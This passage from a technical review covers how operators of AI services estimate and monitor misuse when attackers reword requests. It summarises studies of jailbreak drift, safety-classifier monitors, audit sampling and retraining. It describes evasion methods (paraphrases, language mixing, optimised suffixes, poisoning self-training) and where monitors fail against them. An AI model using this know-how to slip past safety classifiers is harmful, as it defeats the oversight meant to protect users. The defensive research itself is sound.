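4. Train another classifier to separate this resampled data from the new traffic, and use it to estimate how much of the traffic is new.
5. Combine the two classifiers, so that each request gets a score for every known class and for the new one.

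In tests on seven datasets, including newsgroup posts, skin diseases and tumour cells, the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the data. PULSE's average error in estimating that share ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates each known class's share separately and subtracts the total from 100%, had errors of up to 39 points. PULSE's errors are modest for a class that makes up a quarter of the data, but too large to detect one that makes up 0.5%.

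Ordinary changes in benign traffic are probably a greater obstacle. If a new product feature brings in requests of a kind the operator hasn't seen, those requests also count as a new class. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions that identify a new class under label shift are not enough when the known classes change in more than their proportions. The method in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* also requires the distribution within each known class to stay fixed.

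In principle, an open-set method could also catch reworded requests by treating them as a new class, but in the halved-recall example that class would be 0.1% of traffic, well below the errors above.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence of how attacks change over time. Its dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains 19,650 benign requests and 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

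Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on reusable prompts. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 prompts and their vote counts over time from 188 archived copies of the site. They drew ten prompts for each day, which produced 3,000 examples. Half the draws favoured prompts with many votes, to imitate novices, and the other half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The popularity of these jailbreaks in the dataset is therefore partly simulated. Another 900 examples came from online forums, and the researchers relabelled them by hand. The benign requests are real ones from WildChat.

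Nearly all the jailbreaks lacked a harmful question, so Piet and colleagues attached a random one to each. As a result, the jailbreak techniques in this dataset change, but the mix of harm categories doesn't drift.

When a detector was trained on the first month and left unchanged for the next nine, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The table compares the share it caught with the shares caught by detectors retrained every week, either with correct labels or through self-training. In self-training, the previous week's detector labels the new requests, and the next one learns from those labels as if they were correct.

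| Detector | Whole period, 1% false positives | Whole period, 0.1% false positives | Last month, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Self-training worked as well as training on correct labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector still detected nearly all of the following week's attacks, so its labels could be used to train the next detector on what was new about them.

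The drift would also have had little effect on a label-shift estimate. If recall falls from 99.8% to 94.5%, the estimated share of jailbreaks is about 5% too low, a much smaller error than in the halved-recall example.

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't write jailbreaks to get past it. The drift they measured has other causes, such as AI companies training their models against known jailbreaks, which pushes users towards new ones. It is therefore little evidence of how fast requests would change if attackers were working against the classifier itself. Self-training would be especially vulnerable in that case, because the old detector would label successful rewordings as benign and the new one would learn to let them through.

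Self-training also had limits without any adaptive attackers:

- With only one week of labelled data to start from, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for correct labels. When the researchers retrained every two months instead of weekly, it did no better than the detector trained once.
- Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data reduced recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly worse than not retraining.
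- When they kept the language model frozen and retrained only its final layer, self-training lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6%.

The detector would also learn from worse labels on real traffic, because jailbreaks would be rarer there than in this dataset, where they make up about a sixth of the examples. If jailbreaks made up only 0.1% of traffic, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the detector's jailbreak labels wrong.

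Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset. It caught 10% of the prompts that got a harmful response using one method and 14% using the other. If attackers switched to such methods, a label-shift estimate based on this detector would count only about a tenth of their requests.

One proposal for such cases is active monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect on the model instead of its wording. When a request gets a harmful response, the system replaces the harmful question with ten others and counts how many kinds of harm the model then produces. Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful prompts from one unseen method and 79% from the other. On the main dataset, at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks and 81.5% of all attempts. Its performance didn't decline over the ten months.

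### How much of the drift is copying?

Many users copy attacks that somebody else has posted. If the wording of these prompts stays the same and the operator treats each known prompt as its own class, changes in their popularity are label shift. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, 76 prompts account for 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks, so much of the drift is a change in the shares of fixed types. A newly posted prompt falls outside the known classes until the operator has labelled examples of it.

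The dataset can't show how common copying is, though, because Piet and colleagues built it by drawing the same prompts repeatedly. Real users may edit what they copy. The 2023 data also may not represent current attacks well.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages in real conversations stayed roughly stable over time, while the toxicity of the models' responses fell in June 2023. Jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than normal conversations. We would expect these results if most users kept reusing simple, familiar attacks. But toxicity and complexity are coarse measures, and a classifier could score a reworded request very differently from the original even if the two matched on both.

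Anthropic's more recent study of banned accounts found a change within the cyberattack category. If phishing requests in 2026 still look like those of 2025, even that change may be only in how common each type of request is, while the types themselves stay the same.

Users with little to gain are probably the most likely to copy existing attacks, because writing a new one isn't worth the effort. Label-shift estimates should be most reliable for these users and are least reliable for determined attackers, who have the most reason to reword their requests and may do the most damage.

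## How can an operator tell whether only the mix has changed?

With only unlabelled traffic, an operator can sometimes show that more than the mix has changed, but can never show that only the mix has changed. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), nobody can verify the label-shift or covariate-shift assumption without labels from the new period, or therefore predict how well a correction will work on a given dataset. Unlabelled traffic can still contradict the predictions that label shift makes, but it can't contradict covariate shift, because the old p(y|x) could hold whatever the new distribution of requests looks like.

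### Why predicted-class counts nearly always fit

BBSE has as many equations as unknown shares, so almost any set of prediction rates has an exact solution. When half of the attackers reworded their requests in the earlier example, solving the equations gave 0.8% fraud and 0.1% cyberattacks, with no residual to suggest a mistake.

The exception is when the correction gives an impossible answer, such as a negative share for a class. The classifier in that example labels 0.2% of benign requests as cyberattacks, and a higher share of every other class. If it suddenly labels only 0.1% of all traffic as cyberattacks, no mix of requests can explain the drop, so its error rates must have changed. Small negative shares are weaker evidence because they also arise by chance when a class is rare. An operator who replaces negative shares with zero should record the original values first.

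Some tests for "detecting label shift" check whether the mix has changed, not whether it is the only thing that has changed. Lipton and colleagues compare the rates of predicted classes in two periods and prove that, under label shift, those rates stay the same only if the mix does. Their test therefore assumes label shift, as does the likelihood-ratio test that Saerens and colleagues recommend. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also treats detection as a test of whether the distribution of labels has changed. A positive result can show that fraud has become more common, but not that fraud requests still look the same.

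### Is the new score distribution a mixture of the old ones?

Full scores let an operator test whether only the mix has changed, because they provide more equations than there are unknown shares. For example, a classifier might divide a single harm score into four bands and flag the top two. The last three columns show requests per 100,000.

| Score band | Benign requests | Harmful requests | Before, 1% harmful | Misuse halves | Misuse stays at 1%, attackers reword |
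|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 10% | 96,130 | 96,565 | 96,230 |
| Medium | 2.5% | 20% | 2,675 | 2,588 | 2,925 |
| High | 0.4% | 30% | 696 | 548 | 696 |
| Very high | 0.1% | 40% | 499 | 300 | 149 |
| Flagged | 0.5% | 70% | 1,195 | 848 | 845 |

In the last column, rewording has moved most of the very high scores down to medium or low. The number of flags is almost the same as when misuse halves, so an operator who only counts flags would estimate a harmful share of 0.5% in both cases.

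An operator can distinguish the two cases by estimating the harmful share from each score band separately. When misuse halves, every band gives 0.5%. After the rewording, the very high band gives 0.12%, the high band 1.0% and the medium band 2.4%. No single share fits all the bands, so the distribution of scores within at least one class must have changed.

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this idea into a formal test for two classes. It works as follows:

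1. Use labelled source data to estimate the cumulative distribution of scores within each class, which gives the share of requests at or below each score.
2. Mix the two distributions in every possible proportion. For each mixture, find the largest gap between its cumulative distribution and that of the new traffic, a measure called the Kolmogorov distance. The smallest of these distances is the test statistic T.
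3. Estimate the new harmful share, and fit a smooth density to the old scores in each class.
4. Draw many artificial datasets from those densities, with the same sample sizes as the real data and the estimated harmful share. The assumption holds in all of them by construction.
5. Calculate T for each artificial dataset. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the real one. (The published algorithm has the inequality the other way round, apparently a misprint.)

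A low p-value means that no mixture of the old score distributions for each class fits the new traffic well. The test requires only that the distribution of scores within each class stay fixed, which is a weaker condition than a fixed distribution of texts. Estimating the mix from scores also requires only this weaker condition.

In simulations with four kinds of score distribution, Vaz and colleagues changed the share of positive cases from 20% to 60%. The test wrongly rejected the assumption about 5% of the time, as intended, and usually detected changes in the scores of the negative class. It missed some of them because a false assumption can still fit the data perfectly. For example, if negative cases start to score exactly as positive cases used to, the new data look as if every case were positive.

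The exception that matters most for misuse is when the test passes even though more than the mix has changed. If half of all attackers learn to write requests that score exactly like benign ones, the new distribution of scores is the same as if benign users had replaced those attackers. No test on unlabelled scores could distinguish the two cases. The test can catch only rewording that leaves an unusual pattern of scores.

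A change in how harmful requests score is also hard to detect when those requests are rare. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, no change in their scores can move the cumulative distribution by more than 0.1 percentage points. Sampling noise in the labelled benign requests can produce a gap that large unless the operator has nearly two million of them. Vaz and colleagues allow other distance measures, and one that concentrates on high scores would suit misuse better. In the table, if 0.5% of requests were harmful, about 300 very high scores would be expected, give or take about 35 by chance. The actual count is 149, far outside that range. The operator must still know precisely how often benign requests score that high.

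When the test rejects, the operator should first check whether the classes are too coarse. If the relative shares of fraud and cyberattacks change and the classifier scores the two differently, a test with a single harmful class can reject even though label shift holds for each category. The operator can extend the test to search over all mixes of benign requests, fraud and cyberattacks. If one fits, the operator can apply the correction to the finer classes.

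### Comparing texts as well as scores

Lipton and colleagues suggest a test that can use more information than the score. The operator estimates the weights with BBSE and applies them to the labelled source requests so that their mix matches the estimated new mix. The operator then compares the reweighted requests with the new traffic using a kernel two-sample test, which measures the distance between the two sets from similarities among the examples. If label shift is a good approximation, sampling noise and error in the weights should be enough to explain the distance.

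The comparison can use any features of the request, such as its embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. A disguised attack may have a score similar to a benign request's but an embedding unlike that of any earlier benign request, so the kernel test could detect a difference that the score test could not.

This extra sensitivity means the test may reject even when misuse looks the same as before, for example if a new product feature changes the embeddings by bringing in harmless questions on an unfamiliar topic. Lipton and colleagues note that two-sample tests become much harder in high dimensions, and they sketch this test without trying it on data that violate the assumption. An operator would have to find out how often it rejects in ordinary weeks.

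### Do two classifiers agree?

Wu and Resnick suggest a check that needs a second classifier but no new labels. The operator calibrates both classifiers on the same labelled source data, then uses each to estimate the new harmful share twice, once assuming that the score distributions within each class are fixed and once assuming that the calibration curves are fixed. The assumption under which the two classifiers' estimates agree is the more plausible one.

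The earlier simulations fit this idea. When the class distributions were fixed, the strong and weak classifiers differed by at most about one percentage point under the right assumption and by nearly 30 points under the wrong one.

For misuse, the check is most useful when rewording fools one classifier but not the other. If the first classifier's recall halves and the second's stays the same, their label-shift estimates will differ by about a factor of two. But Wu and Resnick specify independent classifiers, and guard models are often trained on similar data. Two models that miss the same requests would give the same wrong estimate. A model that reads the text and a detector that looks at account behaviour would make a better pair, because an attacker who rewords a request doesn't automatically change the account's behaviour.

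### Sequential tests with some labels

Operators watch their traffic continuously, so false alarms from ordinary tests accumulate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every day, would raise a false alarm about once every three weeks. Several methods from 2026 avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If that hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks.

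Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, applies this to a correction that the operator has chosen in advance. Whenever a new label arrives, the test multiplies the stake by

corrected probability of the true label / original probability of the true label.

In the earlier worked example, the correction raised a request's probability of being a cyberattack from 0.25 to 0.584. The stake is multiplied by 2.3 if that request turns out to be a cyberattack, by 0.58 if it turns out to be benign, and by 0.15 if it turns out to be fraud. These factors average exactly 1 when the original scores are right, so the stake isn't expected to grow. If the corrected scores are right instead, about a dozen requests like this one would bring the stake to 20.

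The operator may choose which requests to label, as long as the choice doesn't depend on what the labels turn out to be. It can therefore skip requests that are almost certainly benign, since they barely change the stake. But the operator must fix the weights before the labels arrive, so if it estimates the weights with BBSE, it needs separate data for the test.

A stake of 20 supports the correction over the old scores, but it doesn't prove label shift. Choi points out that weights of the wrong size can also pass if they point in the right direction. The guarantee also requires the original scores to be calibrated. If a guard model leans towards "safe", a correction that raises its harm scores could pass even though the mix hasn't changed.

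It also matters which requests the operator labels. In the halved-recall example, the correction happened to be right for requests the classifier flagged as cyberattacks but wrong for those it passed. An operator who labelled only flagged requests would find evidence supporting the correction, even though it hides missed attacks.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines a few labelled examples with a larger unlabelled batch. At each step, the method trains a model on the new labels and uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled examples. It then compares a summary of those predictions with the results of the same procedure on datasets drawn from the old distribution. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. In simulations, adding this method to existing tests made them more likely to detect a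 rise in the positive share from 50% to 52% with 15 labelled examples per step. The improvement was greatest when the inputs were only weakly related to the labels.

However, the method detects a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels but can't tell what kind of shift it is. Tenzer and colleagues must assume that p(x|y) is fixed to conclude that the class shares have changed, or that p(x) is fixed to conclude that p(y|x) has changed. If attackers reworded their requests, the test could raise an alarm, and an operator who had assumed label shift would read it as a change in the amount of misuse.

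A third method tracks the classifier's error rate directly. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use an auxiliary model, such as a language model acting as a judge, to label a large batch of data, then use a small set of true labels to remove the judge's bias. Suppose the classifier's error rate on a large unlabelled batch is 3.2% according to the judge's labels. On a smaller sample, it is 3.0% according to the judge's labels and 4.0% according to human reviewers' labels. The corrected estimate for the large batch is then 3.2% + (4.0% − 3.0%) = 4.2%.

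The method raises an alarm when it can show that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. Its limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift and any quality of judge, but it requires true labels at every step.

An alarm of this kind can go off even when the label-shift assumption holds. If the classifier misses many cyberattacks and these become more common, its error rate rises even though only the mix has changed. The monitor can also miss a real failure of the assumption. When recall on cyberattacks halved in the earlier example, misses rose from 80 to 140 per 100,000 requests, which added only 0.06 percentage points to the overall error rate. An operator who cares about rare harms would have to track missed attacks separately.

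### A score monitor on four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no labels. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier scores and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. Leong set the threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

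The test covered two small fine-tuned classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts that mix languages
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that an algorithm had optimised to mislead a classifier

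Repeating each test with 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other runs failed because of false alarms, and the monitor never missed a change. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect a change. The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while the optimised suffixes took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma.

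These results provide little evidence about whether label shift holds. The streams went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the class shares changed along with the wording. As Leong acknowledges, the alarm responds to both. A surge of familiar fraud requests and a surge of reworded ones could trigger the same alarm, but the standard correction suits only the first. In one of the five conditions, the software also truncated long texts. Two-thirds of the supposedly harmful examples therefore contained only the harmless text around the harmful passage, and the monitor detected those as well.

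The changes were also much larger than most operators would see. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, the monitor with a window of 100 detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at a 4% share, but took about 930 prompts. A rise in misuse from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic is far below either level.

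Ordinary variety in benign traffic also caused false alarms. Leong set the threshold on one source of harmless prompts, then ran DeBERTa on a harmless mixture that also included assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set the threshold on traffic that includes normal changes between weekdays, products and languages. Even then, the monitor is most useful for signaling when to investigate, since it can't identify what has changed.

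### Why the reweighted prediction sets collapsed

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to repair its conformal prediction sets, which are meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. It gives more weight to held-out source examples that resemble the new traffic. This is a correction for covariate shift, with weights equal to the density ratio q(x)/p(x).

To estimate that ratio, the system trains a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only a few hundred examples, so the regression could separate old from new perfectly for three of the four classifiers. It then gave every held-out example almost no chance of belonging to the new traffic, so each one received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the correction had almost no effect.

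The failure is easy to overlook. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, was about 300 out of 300, which would normally suggest that there is no problem with the weights. Part of the separation also came from overfitting. When Leong randomly split harmless prompts into two groups, the regression for Text-Moderation separated them with 94% accuracy on its training data but did hardly better than chance on held-out data.

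Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before the regression prevented the collapse for both guard models. On the public jailbreaks, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure how large the sets became, so some of this gain may come from sets that include both labels and are therefore uninformative.

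The test also changed more than a covariate-shift correction allows for, since all the held-out examples were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful. Label-shift weights wouldn't have helped either, because they depend only on the class, so every held-out example would have received the same weight. Reweighting can't show how a classifier scores harmful requests if the reference data contain none.

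### Which check suits which change?

The table shows what an operator should expect from each check with ample data. The last column compares new labels with the corrected scores.

| What has changed | Test on score mixtures | Kernel test on embeddings | Labels from current traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of known classes | Passes | Passes | Agree |
| Rewording gives harmful requests an unusual pattern of scores | Rejects | Probably rejects | Disagree |
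| Rewording makes harmful requests score like benign ones | Passes | May reject | Disagree, if reviewers recognise the harm |
| The mix of requests within one category | Rejects if their scores differ | Rejects if their texts differ | Usually disagree |
| The usage policy, but not the requests | Passes | Passes | Disagree |

The score test is the best routine check because it needs few resources and examines the distributions that the correction relies on. A second classifier helps when rewording causes errors in only one of the two models. The sequential tests suit an operator who already gets a steady supply of labels.

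If harmful requests score like benign ones or the policy has changed, an operator can answer this question only by labelling current traffic. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from the new period and checking which properties have stayed the same. That sample has to include requests that the classifier passed. In the halved-recall example, the corrected scores imply about two cyberattacks among 5,000 requests that the classifier labelled benign, but there are about seven. Labelling 5,000 such requests would usually reveal the error, provided the reviewers can recognise the attacks. Where reviewers can't judge intent from the text, the labels have to come from investigations.

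## What can be done when the requests themselves have changed?

When attackers reword their requests, reweighting old data cannot restore the classifier's scores, because the old data contain no examples of the new wording. The operator needs new labels or a different assumption about how requests change.

| Repair | New labels needed | Assumption it drops | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
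| Measure the mix with an audit sample | Thousands per estimate | Anything about how the classifier scores requests | The labels are right |
| Measure the classifier's error rates again | Thousands, most of them for requests it passed | Requests look as they did in the source period | They stay the same until the next audit |
| Add a layer that corrects the classifier's verdicts | Hundreds per change | Requests look as they did in the source period | The classifier's internal state still separates harmful requests from benign ones |
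| Retrain on selected new examples | Hundreds to thousands | Requests look as they did in the source period | The new examples are typical of what comes next |
| Retrain on the classifier's own labels | None, or a few dozen a month | Requests look as they did in the source period | Change is gradual and class shares are steady |

### Sampling more where harm is likely

Suppose a service receives a million requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten harmful requests, so the estimated share would be uncertain by about 62% either way.

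The operator can get more from the same labeling effort by using the classifier to guide the sampling. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the classifier flags 5,895 of the million requests. The operator labels a random 2,000 of the flagged requests and a random 8,000 of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,895 | 994,105 |
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 |
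| Requests labelled | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance of selection | 33.9% | 0.80% |
| Harmful requests found, on average | 305 | 0.8 |
| Requests that each one represents | 2.95 | 124 |
| Estimated harmful requests | 900 | 100 |

This sample contains about 306 harmful requests instead of ten. They make up 3.1% of the sample, about 30 times their share of traffic, so the operator has to weight each labelled request by the inverse of its probability of selection. The weighted estimate is right on average, and its uncertainty falls from 62% to about 23%.

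If half of the attackers the classifier used to catch reword their requests and get through, recall drops to 45%, and a label-shift estimate would put the harmful share at 0.05%. The audit's estimate would still average 0.1%, because it would find about four harmful requests among the 8,000 passed requests it samples and count each as 124. Its uncertainty would grow to about 52%. A worse classifier therefore makes the audit less precise, but the audit stays unbiased as long as every request has some chance of selection and the operator records that chance.

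### Pinterest's daily audit

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run a system like this every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to posts violating a given policy. The system selects each post with a probability proportional to

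w = C × (s + ε),

where C is the number of views that day, s a risk score from Pinterest's safety models and ε a small constant. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection, and a post without a score gets the day's median. If p is a post's selection probability and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p),

summed over the sampled posts. An AI service could use the same formula with C = 1 for every request.

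In three policy areas, sampling by scores as well as views found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, the system can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Pinterest keeps the actual shares confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare these violations are.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that gets worse at separating violations from other posts. The estimate's bias stayed below 0.3% of the true share of violations, but its confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration. Violations made up 0.5% of the simulated posts, and the simulation did not include anyone trying to get a low score.

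Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In another simulation, selecting requests in proportion to their score narrowed the interval by 46% compared with ignoring the score. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because the occasional low-scoring violation then carried a very large weight. An operator who expects evasion should therefore favour high scores only moderately.

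### Who labels the sample?

Pinterest labels the posts with a language model that accepts both text and images. The model receives the post and an expert-reviewed description of the policy, then returns a label, a short reason and its confidence. This costs about 95% less per label than human review.

Before using a model for a new policy, Pinterest tests it on a gold set, which is a set of examples labelled by policy experts, and compares the model's measurements with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) explains that a gold set should cover important edge cases as well as ordinary content. After launch, people label a random subset of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on updated gold sets.

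These checks matter because a labeller's false positives distort the estimate just as a classifier's do. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will label about 0.19% of requests harmful, and about half of those labels will be wrong. Dobi and colleagues correct for this by putting the labeller's error rates, instead of the classifier's, into the formula that recovers the harmful share from a flag count. They estimate those rates on requests drawn by the same sampling method, because a more convenient test set could contain easier cases.

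In the audit above, such a labeller would wrongly mark about eight of the 8,000 passed requests as harmful. Each counts as 124 requests, so together they would roughly double the estimate. A person could remove nearly all of this error by rechecking the nine or so passed requests labelled harmful. Similarly, after an alert, experts at Pinterest review the violations that influence the estimate most.

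Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, never to remove a post or punish a user, so users can't learn by trial and error what the labeller catches. An AI company could keep its audit labels separate from enforcement for the same reason. But a language model that sees only the text can't judge intent any better than a human reviewer can, and the labeller may also miss a disguised request that gets past the classifier.

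### Updating the confusion matrix

Audited labels also show how the classifier's errors have changed. For each true class, the operator adds up the weights of the sampled requests that received each predicted class, then divides each sum by the true class's total weight. The results form that class's new row in the confusion matrix.

After the rewording in the audit example, the weighted counts are about 450 harmful requests flagged and 550 passed, so the new recall is 45%. A single audit measures recall poorly, because the 550 is estimated from only about four requests. If the audit found exactly four, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 77%. Pooling ten such audits would narrow the range to about 39% to 54%, as long as attackers didn't change their wording again in the meantime.

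The audit measures the mix directly, so the operator needs the new matrix only afterwards, when it has only unlabelled traffic. In the earlier three-class example, where half of the people sending cyberattack requests reworded them, BBSE estimated that cyberattacks had fallen from 0.2% to 0.1% of traffic. With an updated row for cyberattacks, BBSE would estimate 0.2% again. The operator can also use the same weighted labels to recalibrate the scores.

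### Correcting verdicts without retraining

An updated confusion matrix improves the estimated mix but doesn't help the classifier recognise reworded requests. Sandoval and Topcu's wrapper is meant to do that without changing the classifier. For each prompt and response, a probe (a small linear model that takes the classifier's internal state as input) estimates the probability that the verdict is wrong. The wrapper reverses the verdict if that probability exceeds 50%. It uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.

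The probes are separate because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Sandoval and Topcu found that separate probes matched the operator's policy more often than a shared one in all 60 comparisons. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the wrapper caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items the classifier had missed.

The probes could also supply new harm scores. For a "safe" verdict, the probability of harm is the probability that the verdict is wrong, and for an "unsafe" verdict it is the probability that the verdict is right. On held-out data with the same mix, the probes' calibration error was between 1.1% and 1.4%.

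Sandoval and Topcu tested drift with Llama Guard 3 by adding their ten held-out harm categories, one at a time, to a stream of ordinary test items. They raised each category's share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. A monitor that counted probable errors raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 items from the new category had arrived. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 unchanged streams. A simpler monitor that compared score distributions also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4% and with no false alarms.

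After an alarm, the operator labels 300 items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. It accepts the new probes if recall and the false-positive rate are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift. Otherwise it labels more items and refits again, up to a limit of 1,200 items plus the 300 for testing. This procedure repaired 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels. When the researchers removed the limit and kept labeling until they ran out of data, it repaired 87. With the limit, it repaired all ten fraud episodes and six of the ten disinformation episodes.

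An episode counted as "repaired" if performance was within the tolerance, whether or not the new probes had helped. Among the 79 successes, recall rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The test was imprecise, because recall measured on 300 items had a standard error of three to seven points. After one episode failed the test, the researchers retrained the classifier itself, but the old classifier with refitted probes later passed on a larger test set.

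Repeated repairs exposed a more serious weakness. When several campaigns followed one another, the monitor treated each repaired campaign as part of normal traffic. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign then raised no alarm, and one of these missed campaigns was fraud. Without an alarm, the operator collects no labels and so can't know whether the campaign did any harm. Audits on a fixed schedule would avoid this.

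Sandoval and Topcu's method assumes no adversary, although they call the added categories attacks, and nobody in the experiment reworded anything to evade the probes. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal state. When the probes used only the classifier's confidence score, they caught far fewer of the items it had missed, because it had confidently labeled many of them safe.

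### Retraining on selected examples

*DriftGuard* changes the classifier itself. When any of several monitors detects a change, the system briefly retrains a small part of the model on 800 recent examples. It favours toxic comments that the model scored low, non-toxic comments that it scored high, and uncertain cases.

In one test, the classifier was trained on older posts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, and applied to newer ones. In the other, it was trained on a standard toxicity dataset and applied to DynaHate, which contains hate speech written to fool classifiers. The table shows recall on toxic comments.

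| Method | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 84.5% | 71.1% |
| 800 random examples, half of them toxic | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| 800 selected examples | 87.8% | 85.2% |

A monitor that compared the overall distribution of text didn't reach its threshold in either test. In Civil Comments, attacks on people's identity had become more common, but this hardly changed the text as a whole.

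Judging by the published accuracy and recall, the gain on DynaHate came with a rise in the share of non-toxic comments wrongly flagged, from about 63% to 71%. A rate that high would make the classifier useless on mostly benign traffic. On Civil Comments, the share stayed at about 21%.

It is also unclear how much selecting the examples helped. *DriftGuard* reports that random examples gave lower recall than selected ones, but also that missed toxic comments made up a smaller share of all comments with random examples. Both can't be true on the same test set. The Civil Comments figures are consistent only if a third of the test comments were toxic for one method and half for the other, so the comparison between the two methods is unreliable.

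The labelling effort also goes beyond the 800 examples. The system selects them by their true labels and uses other labelled examples to set a new threshold, so the DynaHate test needed a pool of 3,000 labelled comments. If only 0.1% of traffic were harmful, an operator would have to label far more requests to find enough harmful ones, unless they used scores to guide the search.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

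Pseudo-labelling avoids most of that effort by treating the classifier's confident predictions as correct labels. This kind of self-training worked on slowly changing jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) applied pseudo-labelling to malware detection, where attackers also have a reason to disguise what they send.

Each month, one malware-detection method adds new files that the detector has labelled with high confidence to the original training data, then retrains the detector. It uses a different confidence threshold for each class. On one Android dataset, tuning led to thresholds of 96% to 98% for benign files but only 63% to 70% for malware. The high benign threshold keeps disguised malware from entering the training data as benign, and the lower malware threshold lets the detector learn from malware that has changed.

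On another Android dataset, a standard detector that was never updated missed 65.6% of malware. Updating it with pseudo-labels reduced this to 56.6% and lowered the false-positive rate from 0.66% to 0.24%. With correct labels every month, it missed 41.2%. Self-training can fail badly when a detector trains on its own wrong labels. An older method in the same comparison ended up flagging 92% of benign files in a Windows dataset.

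The theory behind *ADAPT* assumes that the data change gradually, that a good classifier can separate the classes at every stage, and that the class shares stay the same. Label-shift correction assumes that only the class shares change. Neither covers a month in which fraud doubles and fraudsters also change their wording. In practice, pseudo-labelling may tolerate some change in the mix. In the Android dataset where it reduced misses to 56.6%, malware fell from 9.3% of the training files to 3.9% of the test files.

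Alam and colleagues don't address deliberate evasion or poisoning, in which an attacker submits examples designed to teach the detector something false.

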